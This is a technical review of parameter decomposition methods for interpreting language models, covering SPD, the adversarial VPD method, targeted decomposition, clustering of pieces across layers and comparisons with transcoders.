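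Another way to link pieces is to compare what one writes with what another reads. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) do this in *Weights Read and Write Features*, using a related method trained on all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small. For two pieces that act in sequence, their score multiplies the overlap between the first piece's writing direction and the second's reading direction by a measure of how strongly the two pieces act together. In principle, the score would connect the steps of induction at token B without anyone needing to know the task, because layer 1 writes the copy of A there and layer 2's key reads it.

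In a known induction head of GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues found one query piece that responds to names and one key piece that responds to tokens following names. Removing the pair suppressed the head's induction pattern. The two pieces are still separate, and together they are less specific than the circuit because they can make a name attend to tokens that follow any name, whereas induction requires the same name. Cao and colleagues note that they found a piece for "token following a name" but not for "token after John". Matching the exact name presumably depends on many pairs together, so a general induction mechanism may need many pieces even within one head.

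### Two facts in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Riggs Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small, using just two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They do not list the matrices they decomposed. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the work as covering "a single layer of GPT2-small", but the training losses use random subsets of the decomposed layers, and the results include a warning about counting active pieces in attention, so the run seems to have covered several layers and both kinds of matrix. Its predictors processed each token separately, without the new attention layer.

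With so little data, SPD can build a few new pieces in the last layer that write the answer directly, and then mark nearly everything in the earlier layers as unnecessary. This shortcut would make a computation spread over many layers appear to take place in one, even though the pieces still sum to the original weights. To prevent this, the researchers added losses that replace only a random subset of the layers at a time. The layer containing the shortcut is then not always replaced, and when it is, the shortcut may conflict with the original weights in other layers.

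The decomposition had 96 active pieces. Christensen and Riggs Smith focused on three in the first MLP layer, two for "obe" and "Bryant" and one for "Woods". Removing an athlete's directions from GPT-2's own weights sharply lowered the probability of the correct sport for that athlete and had little effect on most of 100 other facts. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

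The researchers suggest that the network may store the link from athlete to sport in this first layer. But a piece that helped the network recognise the name "Woods", and so supported all its predictions about him, could produce the same results. Two sentences about two athletes are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and the experiment does not trace the information through the later layers to the prediction.

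### Ablations that nobody tried

Bushnaq and colleagues later objected that no application of SPD had measured the error under adversarial ablations, which an optimiser chooses to make the error as large as possible. The induction experiment used 16 of its initial 600 pieces, and random masks could have missed a rare combination of the other 584 that changes the prediction. If those 584 have shrunk to almost nothing, no combination of them can change it much. But if some are large and cancel one another, removing only some of them could show that the 16 pieces are not the whole explanation.

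When Bushnaq and colleagues traced computations in their own language model, adversarial ablation seemed important for identifying which pieces the output needed. They think this casts some doubt on subnetworks found without it. This doubt is less serious for the induction network, because its pieces fit a circuit that other researchers had already established by different means. There was no known circuit to compare with the pieces found for the two facts in GPT-2 small.

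## 2026: decomposing every layer of a small language model

At every training step, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) uses an optimiser to search for ablation masks that change the network's output as much as possible, then adjusts the pieces so that such masks change the output less. Bushnaq and colleagues published the method in May 2026, together with the first decomposition of all the layers of a language model, a small transformer. As in SPD, each piece is a rank-one subcomponent of a single weight matrix, but the procedure that determines which pieces an input needs now uses activations from all layers.

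### Why removing everything at once is too weak a test

The simplest test of a decomposition removes all the supposedly unimportant components together and checks whether the output changes. This test can miss components that matter individually but cancel each other. Suppose that on input $x_1$, component A adds 5 to an output and component B subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so the test would accept an importance of 0 for each, even though removing only B raises the output by 5. Such pairs are easy to create by accident, because adding any matrix to one component and subtracting it from another leaves their sum unchanged.

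Bushnaq and colleagues want to rule this out because explanations of single inputs should combine into an explanation of the whole network. Suppose another input, $x_2$, needs A, while B has no effect there. The explanation of $x_1$ then leaves out both components, and the explanation of $x_2$ includes A. A network with every component that appears in either explanation would contain A without B, and its output on $x_1$ would be 5 too high. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sets of components that explain the two inputs, combining them should be harmless for each:

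$$f\Big(x_1\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1}\theta_i\Big)\approx f\Big(x_1\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big),\qquad f\Big(x_2\Big|\sum_{i\in S_2}\theta_i\Big)\approx f\Big(x_2\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big).$$

This holds if the unimportant components can be absent in any combination. By that standard, A and B both count as important on $x_1$, even though their net effect there is zero.

SPD's random masks would usually reveal the error from this pair. Two independent random masks differ by a third on average, which gives an average error of about 1.7. Random masks are much less effective at finding errors that come from many pieces. For example, 9,800 unimportant pieces might each move an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Random masks would typically produce an error of about 0.3, while an optimiser that keeps the upward pieces and removes the downward ones would produce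 an error of 49.

### Masks that do the most damage

VPD keeps SPD's formula for the masks, $m=g+(1-g)\,r$, where $g$ is a piece's importance and $r$ lies between 0 and 1. SPD draws each $r$ at random. VPD does this too, but adds a loss in which an optimiser chooses them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}}=\max_{r}\;\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}D\big(f(x_b\,|\,W),\,f(x_b\,|\,W'(r))\big).$$

Here $B$ is the number of texts in a batch and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original predictions and those of the masked network. The optimiser calculates how $D$ changes with each $r$, moves every $r$ in the direction that increases $D$, and clips the results to between 0 and 1. Because $D$ is measured on the final outputs, the optimiser can find damaging combinations of pieces from different layers.

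Starting a new search at every training step would take too much compute, so the group keeps the values of $r$ from one step to the next and updates them three times per step. Each value belongs to one place in the batch and one token position. The text in that place changes at every step, so the values cannot adapt to a particular text for long. But they could get stuck where they do little damage, which would make the decomposition look better than it is. To evaluate a decomposition, the group starts a new search for each batch, runs it for many more steps and uses the same masks for all texts in the batch.

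Sharing the masks also keeps the test from becoming too strict. In a network with superposition, mechanisms that an input does not use still add a little interference. The 9,800 small contributions could be this kind of noise, and few people would call all of them important just because some contrived combination adds up to 49. The noise differs between inputs, so one set of masks cannot make it add up on all of them, whereas a systematic fault like the cancelling pair can affect many inputs in the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology. That person would choose pieces by topic, which would be very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated input.

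They have no satisfactory rule for how much robustness is enough. They suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations people are likely to perform, on the inputs those people care about. This makes sense for editing a model, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a set of pieces accounts for a computation, because the answer then depends on what someone plans to do with the pieces.

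### Two changes within each matrix

SPD only encouraged its pieces to sum to the original weights. VPD defines a remainder for each matrix,

$$\Delta^l=W^l-\sum_c U_c^l(V_c^l)^\top,$$

so the pieces and the remainder always sum to the matrix exactly. A remainder can have any rank, which makes it a possible hiding place for complicated computations. VPD therefore fixes its importance at 0. Random and adversarial masks can remove any part of it, and the output has to survive. A separate loss keeps the remainders small.

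The other change addresses rank-one pieces that do two jobs. The piece $u(v_A+v_B)^\top$ has rank one, but it is also the sum of $uv_A^\top$ and $uv_B^\top$, which might belong to unrelated mechanisms. SPD's importance loss has no preference between the two descriptions if the mechanisms are never active together. One piece that is important at 1,000 token positions has the same penalty as two pieces that are important at 500 each. VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than frequency:

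$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}}=\frac1{BT}\sum_{l,c}s_c^l\,\log_2\big(1+s_c^l\big),\qquad s_c^l=\sum_{b,t}|g_{b,t,c}^l|^p,$$

where $T$ is the length of each text in tokens. Before dividing by $BT$, the single piece has a penalty of about 9,970 and the two separate pieces have a combined penalty of 8,970, so separating them lowers the loss. The group gives a partial justification based on description length. Rounding errors in a piece's weights cause harm wherever the piece is important, so a piece that is important more often has to be stored more precisely. But they arrived at the formula largely by experiment.

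This penalty can also help with mechanisms that span layers, although it acts on each piece separately. A piece that does two jobs is active alongside the pieces in other layers that contribute to each job, so it might appear to link two unrelated mechanisms.

VPD also lowers the exponent $p$ from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.5 contributes 0.25 to the importance loss at the start and 0.76 at the end, so the loss becomes closer to a count of active pieces.

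SPD's function for limiting importance had a slight slope below zero, so some masks could become negative. Bushnaq and colleagues found that removing these negative masks largely eliminated the spurious splitting that SPD had shown when the importance penalty was too strong. SPD's division of $W_{out}$ by feature under a strong penalty may therefore have been partly an artefact. If so, the case for leaving that matrix whole is stronger than it seemed in 2025.

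### Importance that takes account of every layer

Each of SPD's predictors received a single number computed from the input to its own matrix. VPD instead uses one transformer to predict all importances. For each token, the transformer receives the activations that enter all the decomposed matrices, and its attention layers also let it use earlier and later tokens.

This solves SPD's problem with the sequential example, where layer 1's pieces are unnecessary when $c=0$ but their predictors had no information about $c$. VPD's predictor also receives the activations that enter layer 2, so it can give layer 1's pieces an importance of 0 when $c=0$. The pieces in the two layers can then be important on exactly the same inputs. Access to later tokens also helps with an induction circuit, because the first A matters only if A appears again.

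The predictor is much larger than the network it helps to explain. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, compared with 28 million in the decomposed matrices. As in SPD, it sets only the lower limit of each mask, but this determines which pieces must stay active. The predictor could therefore do some of the network's computation unless the network still functions with almost any combination of the other pieces, which the adversarial loss is meant to ensure.

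VPD also masks a different random subset of the matrices at each token position, whereas SPD ran the network once for every matrix. Like the adversarial masks, this tests pieces from several layers together. The remainders and the frequency penalty each involve only one matrix at a time.

None of these changes produces a unit that spans layers. VPD's predictor could learn that the four pieces for doubling $x$ are always needed together, but joining them still requires a separate clustering step, as in SPD. VPD's units can span several attention heads within a layer, because the layer's query matrix contains the queries of all its heads. In the language model, none of the query or key pieces in attention layer 1 was limited to one head.

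### What the decomposition contains

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the model on part of The Pile, a large collection of text and code. The model has 67 million weights, a residual stream of width 768 and six attention heads per layer. They decomposed the query, key, value and output matrices and the two MLP matrices in each of the four layers, for a total of 24 matrices. They left out the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors.

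The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents. By the end of training, 9,972 were still alive, meaning that each had an average importance above one in a million.

| Layer | Initial pieces | Alive | Average active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| all | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

Each matrix can have a rank of up to 768, so describing all 24 in the ordinary way may take up to 18,432 rank-one pieces for every token. The 205 active pieces are about 1% of that.

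To measure how much of the model's ability these pieces preserve, the group ran the model with different masks and without the remainders. They report the next-token prediction loss and the fraction of the original training compute the model had needed to reach that loss.

| Masks | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all pieces fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
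| random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| each mask equal to the importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the important pieces, the loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, so the typical probability of the correct next token falls from about 6.7% to 5.3%. This change is modest, but the model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after 11.8% of its training, so the pieces miss much of what it learned later. Random masks give better predictions because they leave the unimportant pieces at half strength on average. If those pieces were irrelevant, the loss would be the same in both cases.

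Training on such masks directly would easily have improved the last four rows, and the group found that it gives almost perfect predictions. They chose not to do this because a decomposition can do well on those masks without capturing more of the model's own computation.

The adversarial results are the stricter test:

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
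| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The model has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. If it gave every token the same probability, the divergence would be at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the optimiser has found masks that make the predictions much worse than uniform guessing, although it can only ablate the remainders and whatever the predictor rates as at least partly unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect or want complete robustness, but they think a better search could achieve much more. When trained without the adversarial loss, the decomposition was vulnerable to masks that made its predictions worse than random.

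The list of 205 pieces per token is therefore enough to approximate the predictions, but some of the omitted pieces can still change them drastically. If the list shows a mechanism's pieces in only two layers, a third layer may still contribute through pieces that were omitted.

A reader of the group's announcement asked whether the method depends on each piece being useful on only a few tokens, since the most important circuits may be useful on many. One of the researchers replied that it could find very general mechanisms. In attention layer 1, one query piece, active on 96.7% of tokens, and one key piece, active on 99.8%, account for the general tendency to attend to the preceding token. Bushnaq and colleagues were less sure that VPD could currently separate two circuits that the model uses on all tokens. In theory, separating them would lower the loss unless the model's use of one was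 perfectly correlated with its use of the other.

### The comparison with transcoders

The group compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model, using each method to replace all four MLP layers at once. A cross-layer transcoder feature writes to several layers by design, so a single feature could supply both layers' contributions to the doubling of $x$, for which VPD needs four pieces. To make the comparison fairer, the group counted active units per module, per reconstructed MLP output and by the total number of weights involved. VPD had the lower loss for a given level of sparsity under all three counts.

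This lead disappeared when the methods had the same training objective. Transcoders normally learn to imitate the output of each MLP layer, whereas VPD learns from the model's final predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the final predictions, in two conditions. In the clean condition, every transcoder receives the original model's activations. In the other, it receives activations that already include errors from transcoders in earlier layers. The table gives the increase in loss.

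| Method | Tested with clean activations | Tested with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| per-layer transcoders trained on clean activations | as low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| per-layer transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | as low as 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD in the conditions they were trained for and failed badly in the others. Cross-layer transcoders did the same. The group concludes that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of approximating each MLP layer faithfully. VPD's stability is good evidence that its pieces do not rely on one such pattern of errors. However, its masks had exposed it to many partial replacements during training, and a transcoder trained on a mixture of conditions might also be more stable.

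These tests provide little evidence about mechanisms that span layers. Every cross-layer transcoder feature can write to several layers and no VPD piece can, regardless of how the model divides its work.

### A stable number of unstable pieces

Transcoders are also prone to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. The group tested VPD for this by training it with half, one, two and four times the original number of pieces. Every version had between 6,500 and 7,000 live pieces, under a different definition of alive that requires a piece to activate at least once per million tokens. In the transcoders, the number of live features grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary, from 4,000 to 32,000.

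VPD could find a constant number of pieces but different pieces each time. To check this, the group repeated the decomposition with different random seeds, matched each piece with its most similar counterpart and averaged the cosine similarities.

| What the group compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD whole rank-one pieces | 0.28 |
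| per-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| cross-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.61 |
| per-layer transcoders, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| cross-layer transcoders, trained on final predictions | 0.35 |

Before training, VPD's reading and writing directions had similarities of only 0.13, so different runs do find some common structure. The value for whole pieces is low largely because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their reading and writing directions, and 0.48 times 0.52 is 0.25. Clustering the pieces into larger components gave an only slightly higher similarity of 0.32.

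Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and they consider faithfulness more important than agreement between seeds. They may be right, but disagreement between seeds weakens one of their tests for feature splitting. They found that 57% of units in a small per-layer transcoder dictionary had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for VPD. But VPD's pieces had low similarity across runs in any case, so few could have had several close matches. The constant number of live pieces is better evidence against feature splitting. Anyone who claims to have found a mechanism that spans layers in a single decomposition should still check whether it appears in another run.

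### Larger models

The group's announcement described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Two months later, however, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) wrote in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that reaching the largest language models would require several orders of magnitude more scale, with no known answers to guide the engineering. They proposed decomposing only the mechanisms that a chosen set of texts requires.

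In their method, targeted parameter decomposition, the remainder is still open to adversarial ablation on the chosen texts, so the individual pieces must reproduce the predictions there. On ordinary text, however, the remainder stays fully on, so mechanisms that only ordinary text needs can be left in it undivided. The method still needs ordinary text because a narrow set of inputs does not fully determine a piece's reading direction. When the researchers left ordinary text out, the pieces reproduced the chosen predictions, but removing those pieces had heavy side effects elsewhere. The earlier decomposition of GPT-2 small on two sentences about athletes had the same limitation.

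Vigouroux and Sharkey extracted the four-layer model's mechanisms for CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the compute used for the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces, with about 90 active per token. The adversarial divergence was 0.45, although on a much narrower kind of text. A model made of only these pieces stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, and failed on all other languages tested.

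They also decomposed a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings, using just two lines of Python code as data. The model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Some of the 248 pieces affected only one of these completions. The researchers swapped the writing directions within pairs of such pieces in layer 9, which made the model give each library the other's abbreviation and had little effect on most other text. The test is demanding because the training had not optimised for such swaps, but the task is a simple memorised association.

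Results across seeds were also more consistent when the four-layer model was decomposed on these two lines, especially for reading directions. But Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that a targeted decomposition may miss redundant mechanisms. If two layers can each produce the same answer, pieces from one may be enough, and the other layer's mechanism can be left in the remainder. The method could then make a computation in two layers look as if it takes place in one. The doubling of $x$ would not have this problem, because the output falls short if either layer's part is missing.

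Cao and colleagues raised a more basic doubt in September 2026. They trained VPD on one matrix in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B. They then gave a language model four text examples on which a piece was active and one from a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
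|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with an added local loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Similarly, removing VPD pieces chosen for their effect on a particular feature edited the model no more precisely than removing random pieces. In the four-layer model, by contrast, Bushnaq and colleagues had found VPD's pieces about as coherent as the features of conventionally trained transcoders, once they ignored importances below 0.1. Cao and colleagues used the same threshold, but the scores for the two larger models stayed near chance.

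Cao and colleagues attribute the problem to VPD's reliance on the final output, which provides a poor training signal for a matrix deep inside a large model. Their local loss instead compares each matrix's reconstructed output with its original output. But adding this loss to VPD helped only slightly, and the matrix in GPT-2 small had about as many layers after it as the one in Gemma, so distance from the output cannot be the whole explanation. Tuning may also have contributed, since they used the same main loss weights for VPD in all three models, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues advise adjusting the importance penalty and the learning rates for each new model. The training runs were also shorter, at 2 billion tokens compared with about 13 billion for the four-layer model.

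Cao and colleagues' own method scores higher, but under weaker requirements. Its pieces need not sum to the original weights, and training does not test whether inactive pieces can be removed in any combination. The local loss also evaluates each matrix separately, so unlike VPD, the method does not directly test whether pieces from different layers still produce the right output together.

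## Grouping pieces from different layers into one component

VPD divides the four-layer language model into 9,972 live pieces, each confined to one matrix. In the toy models of 2025, researchers joined such pieces by eye because they already knew the mechanisms. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote a clustering algorithm that runs after training and groups pieces that the model tends to need at the same token. A group can contain pieces from any number of matrices, so this step lets VPD produce components that span layers. The algorithm would return the doubling of $x$ as one component, but it would also join some unrelated pieces.

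### The cost of a grouping

The algorithm first sets every importance above 0.01 to 1 and the rest to 0, so a piece with an importance of 0.02 counts as fully active. This threshold is low, since Bushnaq and colleagues warn that very small importances are often meaningless, and they used 0.1 when they labelled the pieces. A group counts as active at a token if any of its members is active there.

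Suppose there are $k$ groups, group $i$ is active at $s_i$ tokens, and $r_i$ is the number of rank-one pieces in it. The cost of the grouping is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\big(\log_2 k+\alpha\,r_i\big).$$

This is essentially the description length that Braun and colleagues proposed for APD, summed over all tokens. A reader objected at the time that description length did not justify the penalty on rank. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the penalty by imagining two kinds of recipient. One wants explanations for a whole dataset and can receive a dictionary of all components once, after which naming a component takes only $\log_2 k$ bits. The other wants the explanation of a single token and has no dictionary, so the message must contain the weights themselves and grows with the rank. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much the single-token recipient's needs count.

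Four pieces from four different layers take as many bits to describe as four pieces from one matrix. In the doubling example, every positive $x$ needs all four pieces. With 10,000 groups, $\log_2 k$ is about 13.3, so the four pieces take $53.2+4\alpha$ bits separately and $13.3+4\alpha$ bits as one group. For negative $x$ they take no bits either way, so the single group takes fewer bits overall for any value of $\alpha$.

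### When two pieces merge

Most pieces do not coincide so perfectly. Take two rank-one pieces that are each active at $s$ tokens, and let $c$ be the fraction of those tokens at which the other piece is active too. Separately, they cost $2s(\log_2 k+\alpha)$. As one group they have rank 2 and are active at $(2-c)s$ tokens, because the shared tokens now count only once. If $k$ is large enough to ignore the difference between $k$ and $k-1$, merging changes the cost by

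$$(2-c)s\,(\log_2 k+2\alpha)-2s\,(\log_2 k+\alpha)=s\big[\,2\alpha(1-c)-c\log_2 k\,\big].$$

The cost falls if

$$\alpha<\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

With 10,000 groups, this gives the following limits.

| Share of active tokens in common | Merging lowers the cost if $\alpha$ is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 6.6 |
| 90% | 60 |
| 99% | 658 |
| 100% | no limit |

Bushnaq and colleagues state the same condition. Their general formula for the effect of a merge uses $s_{i,j}$, which they defined earlier as the number of tokens at which both groups are active. In the merge formula, it has to mean the number of tokens at which the merged group is active, which is $(2-c)s$ in this example. With the original definition, every merge would appear to be an improvement, and the improvement from merging two equally frequent pieces would appear greatest if they were never active together.

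The table also shows that $\alpha$ expresses a preference and cannot be a literal count of bits. A rank-one piece of a 768-by-768 matrix contains 1,536 numbers, which take up 24,576 bits at 16 bits each. If $\alpha$ were that large, two pieces would merge only if they shared more than 99.97% of their active tokens.

Treating $k$ and $k-1$ as equal hides the fact that merging two rare pieces can lower the total number of bits even if they are never active together. Each merge leaves one group fewer to choose from, which slightly shortens the name of every other group. With about 205 active pieces per token, this saves roughly 0.03 bits per token. If two pieces never coincide and each is active at a fraction $f$ of all tokens, merging them adds $2\alpha f$ bits per token, because the rank of both now counts whenever either is active. The merge therefore lowers the total when $f$ is below about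 1.5% for $\alpha = 1$, or about 0.2% for $\alpha = 6.6$. The average live piece is active at 2.1% of tokens, and a few pieces that are active almost everywhere pull that average up. A small $\alpha$ could therefore produce groups of rare pieces that the model never uses together.

### The order of merging

At the start, each of the 9,972 pieces is its own group, which gives about 50 million possible pairs. The algorithm ranks the pairs by how much merging them would change the cost, then picks one at random, strongly favoring the top of the list. The probability of picking the pair at rank $J$, counting from 0, is proportional to $e^{-0.2J}$, so the best pair has an 18% chance and the best five together have a 63% chance.

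Bushnaq and colleagues added this randomness because always taking the best merge can lead to a poor grouping overall. But the algorithm never undoes a merge, so an unlucky early choice remains in every later grouping, and two runs on the same pieces can produce different groups. Merging continues until one component is left. The researchers then use the groups from the point where further merging stopped lowering the objective function.

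### What co-activation cannot separate

The merge condition doesn't correct for pieces being active at the same tokens by chance. Suppose two pieces are each active at 90% of tokens, independently of each other. They share 90% of their active tokens by chance, so they merge if $\alpha$ is below 60. Two pieces that are active at every token merge for any $\alpha$. The language model's two pieces for attending to the preceding token, active at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, would merge for any $\alpha$ below about 370 even if they were independent. Merging them makes sense because they work together, but the algorithm would treat any other two pieces with those frequencies the same way, even if one were in the first layer, the other in the last, and neither affected the other.

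Grouping also doesn't distinguish the two kinds of multi-layer mechanism. In the sequential example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, VPD's predictor can rate the pieces in both layers as important on exactly the same inputs. The pieces then merge for any $\alpha$, as the four pieces for doubling $x$ do, so a researcher who looked only at the groups could not tell that one of them contains an intermediate result.

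SPD's weaker predictors could make layer 1's pieces appear active twice as often as layer 2's. This difference might have kept the two steps separate, since they would then merge only if $\alpha$ were below 6.6. VPD's better predictor estimates more accurately when each piece matters, which removes this helpful difference.

The value of $\alpha$ affects the grouping when a network reuses an intermediate result. Suppose one later step uses $h$ on half the tokens where the network computes it, and another uses it on the other half. Each step has one reading piece and one writing piece. If $\alpha$ is below 6.6, the step that computes $h$ merges with one later step and then with the other, so two computations that never occur together end up in one component. If $\alpha$ is above 6.6, all three steps stay separate, even though the network is the same.

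Co-activation also depends on the texts that researchers choose. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe a more drastic case, where pieces from distinct mechanisms merge during training because they always activate together on the chosen texts. Suppose two pieces in the same matrix write $u_1$ and $u_2$, always at strengths 3 and 2 on those texts. A single piece that writes $3u_1+2u_2$ has the same effect there, with half the rank. Once training has merged the two pieces, later clustering cannot recover the distinction between them. For their two lines of Python, the targeted decomposition of the four-layer model had only 77 live pieces, while the full decomposition had 1,708 active pieces on the same lines.

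When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed each line separately and compared the results with the joint decomposition, 18 of the 77 pieces matched only the pieces for numpy, 19 matched only those for pandas, and 32 appeared to serve both. A grouping based on which of the two lines needs a piece could distinguish only these three patterns, however many mechanisms were involved. They conclude that the texts must be varied enough for researchers to separate mechanisms as finely as they want.

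### Mechanisms spread over several tokens

The problems above make groups too large, but attention can make them too small. The algorithm counts two pieces as active together only if they are active at the same token. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore cannot detect circuits spread over several tokens, such as an induction head, whose query and key pieces may never be active at the same token.

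In Christensen and Riggs Smith's two-layer network, clustering by token could group layer 1's query piece with layer 2's key piece. This group would span both layers but contain only part of each step.

If the algorithm counted two pieces as co-active whenever both were active anywhere in the same text, it would merge nearly all common pieces. The texts in VPD's training are 512 tokens long, so a piece that is active at a random 1% of tokens is active at least once in 99.4% of them. A more useful measure would have to account for which tokens interact, perhaps by counting a query piece and a key piece together when one token attends strongly to the other. Bushnaq and colleagues mention correlations between positions as a missed opportunity for shorter descriptions, but don't propose a specific way to use them.

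### The price of grouping after training

VPD groups its pieces only at the end, so it trains them under a stricter test than the finished components must pass. Suppose two rank-one pieces are both unimportant on some input. Their masks $m_1$ and $m_2$ can each take any value from 0 to 1, so the possible ablations fill a square. If the two pieces formed one rank-two component, they would share a mask, which would limit the ablations to the square's diagonal, where $m_1=m_2$.

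The difference matters for pieces that cancel, such as the earlier pair that add 5 to an output and subtract 5 from it. Their error, $5(m_1-m_2)$, is zero on the diagonal but has magnitude 5 at two corners of the square. VPD must therefore assign high importance to both pieces, although a single component containing both, with one shared mask, could have an importance of 0.

Clustering does not correct this afterwards, because a group is active whenever any of its members is. Bushnaq and colleagues call this rule somewhat conservative. If a set of pieces can be absent in any combination, their sum can be absent too, but a sum that can be absent may contain pieces that cannot be absent separately. The cancelling pair would merge and still count as active on an input that needs neither piece. The difference between these two conditions can be larger for a mechanism spread over several layers,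 because $n$ separate masks can take any values in an $n$-dimensional cube, while one shared mask is limited to a line through it. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether this causes substantial problems in practice.

They suggest fixing this by making clustering part of training, so that the current groups determine which masks the optimiser may try. Members of a group could then share a mask even if they were in different layers. This would restore something like the single switch that made APD's components act as units, without requiring each component to have an entry for every weight. The SPD researchers' idea of pieces that have rank one in every matrix would also provide a shared mask, but it would fix the shape of every component in advance. Clustering could let a component contain pieces from any number of matrices.

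Masks are chosen adversarially to protect against accidental cancellation, and sharing them would weaken that protection. If training can group any two pieces that cancel, the adversarial search can no longer mask them separately and expose the error. Explanations could still be consistent, because any explanation that includes one member of a group includes the other. On an input that needs only one of them, the description would contain an unnecessary piece, which the rank penalty would discourage. But the guarantee would hold only for whole groups, so removing a single member, for example to edit one layer, could still cause the error that the shared mask had hidden.

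Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 6,144 pieces each, and had groups of pieces share a switch to make the method lighter. Within a layer, pieces with the same number in the query, key and value matrices switch on and off together, as do those in the attention output matrix and the two MLP matrices. The 442,368 pieces therefore have only 147,456 switches. Cao and colleagues treat pieces that share a switch as having the same meaning. But these pieces are active together by design, so their co-activation is not evidence that the original network uses them jointly. No switch covers more than one layer, so this arrangement does not produce components that span layers.

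### Do the pieces need grouping?

Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used their own clustering. They did not test different values of $\alpha$ very carefully, and they warn that the components they report may not be the best grouping. They already found the individual pieces fairly interpretable, so they did not prioritize improving the algorithm.

This is a reasonable choice for learning what a piece responds to, but it doesn't help identify which other pieces belong to the same mechanism. A piece in layer 0 can have a clear label and still perform only part of a computation that layer 2 completes.

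Some pieces also have no meaning individually, like SPD's two pieces for the hidden identity matrix. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that in such cases there is no reason to expect two training runs to find the same pieces. A good clustering should remove these differences, because different pieces can still add up to the same component. In the language model, however, clustering barely raised the similarity between runs. Either the algorithm often grouped the wrong pieces, or most of the disagreement has another cause.

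One candidate is what Vigouroux and Sharkey call system drift. A query matrix and a key matrix write vectors that attention then compares. If a decomposition rotates both sets of vectors in the same way, the comparison gives the same result, even though the matrices no longer match the originals. Adversarial masks should prevent this, because a partly ablated key matrix has to work with the original query matrix. Yet Vigouroux and Sharkey consistently found that the directions query and key pieces write to were less stable than other directions, and they suspect the same happens between the two matrices of an MLP layer. Adding up the right pieces would not repair drift, because the sums themselves would be different.

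### Other ways to link pieces

*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* also groups pieces after training, but uses a different measure of similarity, the Pearson correlation between the importances of two pieces across inputs. It builds a graph with these correlations as links and divides it by spectral clustering, which looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The method recovered the known circuits in synthetic models.

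Unlike VPD's cost, correlation allows for coincidence. For two pieces that are each active on a fraction $f$ of inputs and share a fraction $c$ of those, it equals

$$\rho=\frac{c-f}{1-f}.$$

Two independent pieces that are active 90% of the time have a correlation of 0, whereas VPD's algorithm would merge them for many values of $\alpha$. However, the importance of a piece that is always active never changes, so it has no correlation with anything. Correlation would therefore miss the only evidence that the two pieces of the hidden identity matrix belong together. It does not distinguish parallel sharing from consecutive steps either, since it is 1 in both the doubling example and the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$ if the importances are correct.

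In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner kept the decomposition method fixed and changed only the similarity measure. Co-activation recovered the known mechanisms better than the main alternative, a measure based on Fisher information that compares how small changes to two pieces would affect the output. Mayner had preregistered the opposite prediction. For the 67-million-weight language model, Mayner also retained a continuous version of co-activation over two other alternatives.

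The toy-model result is good evidence that co-activation is a practical way to match pieces when each feature triggers one function. Like SPD's own toy results, it cannot show whether a measure would separate two unrelated functions that have the same trigger.

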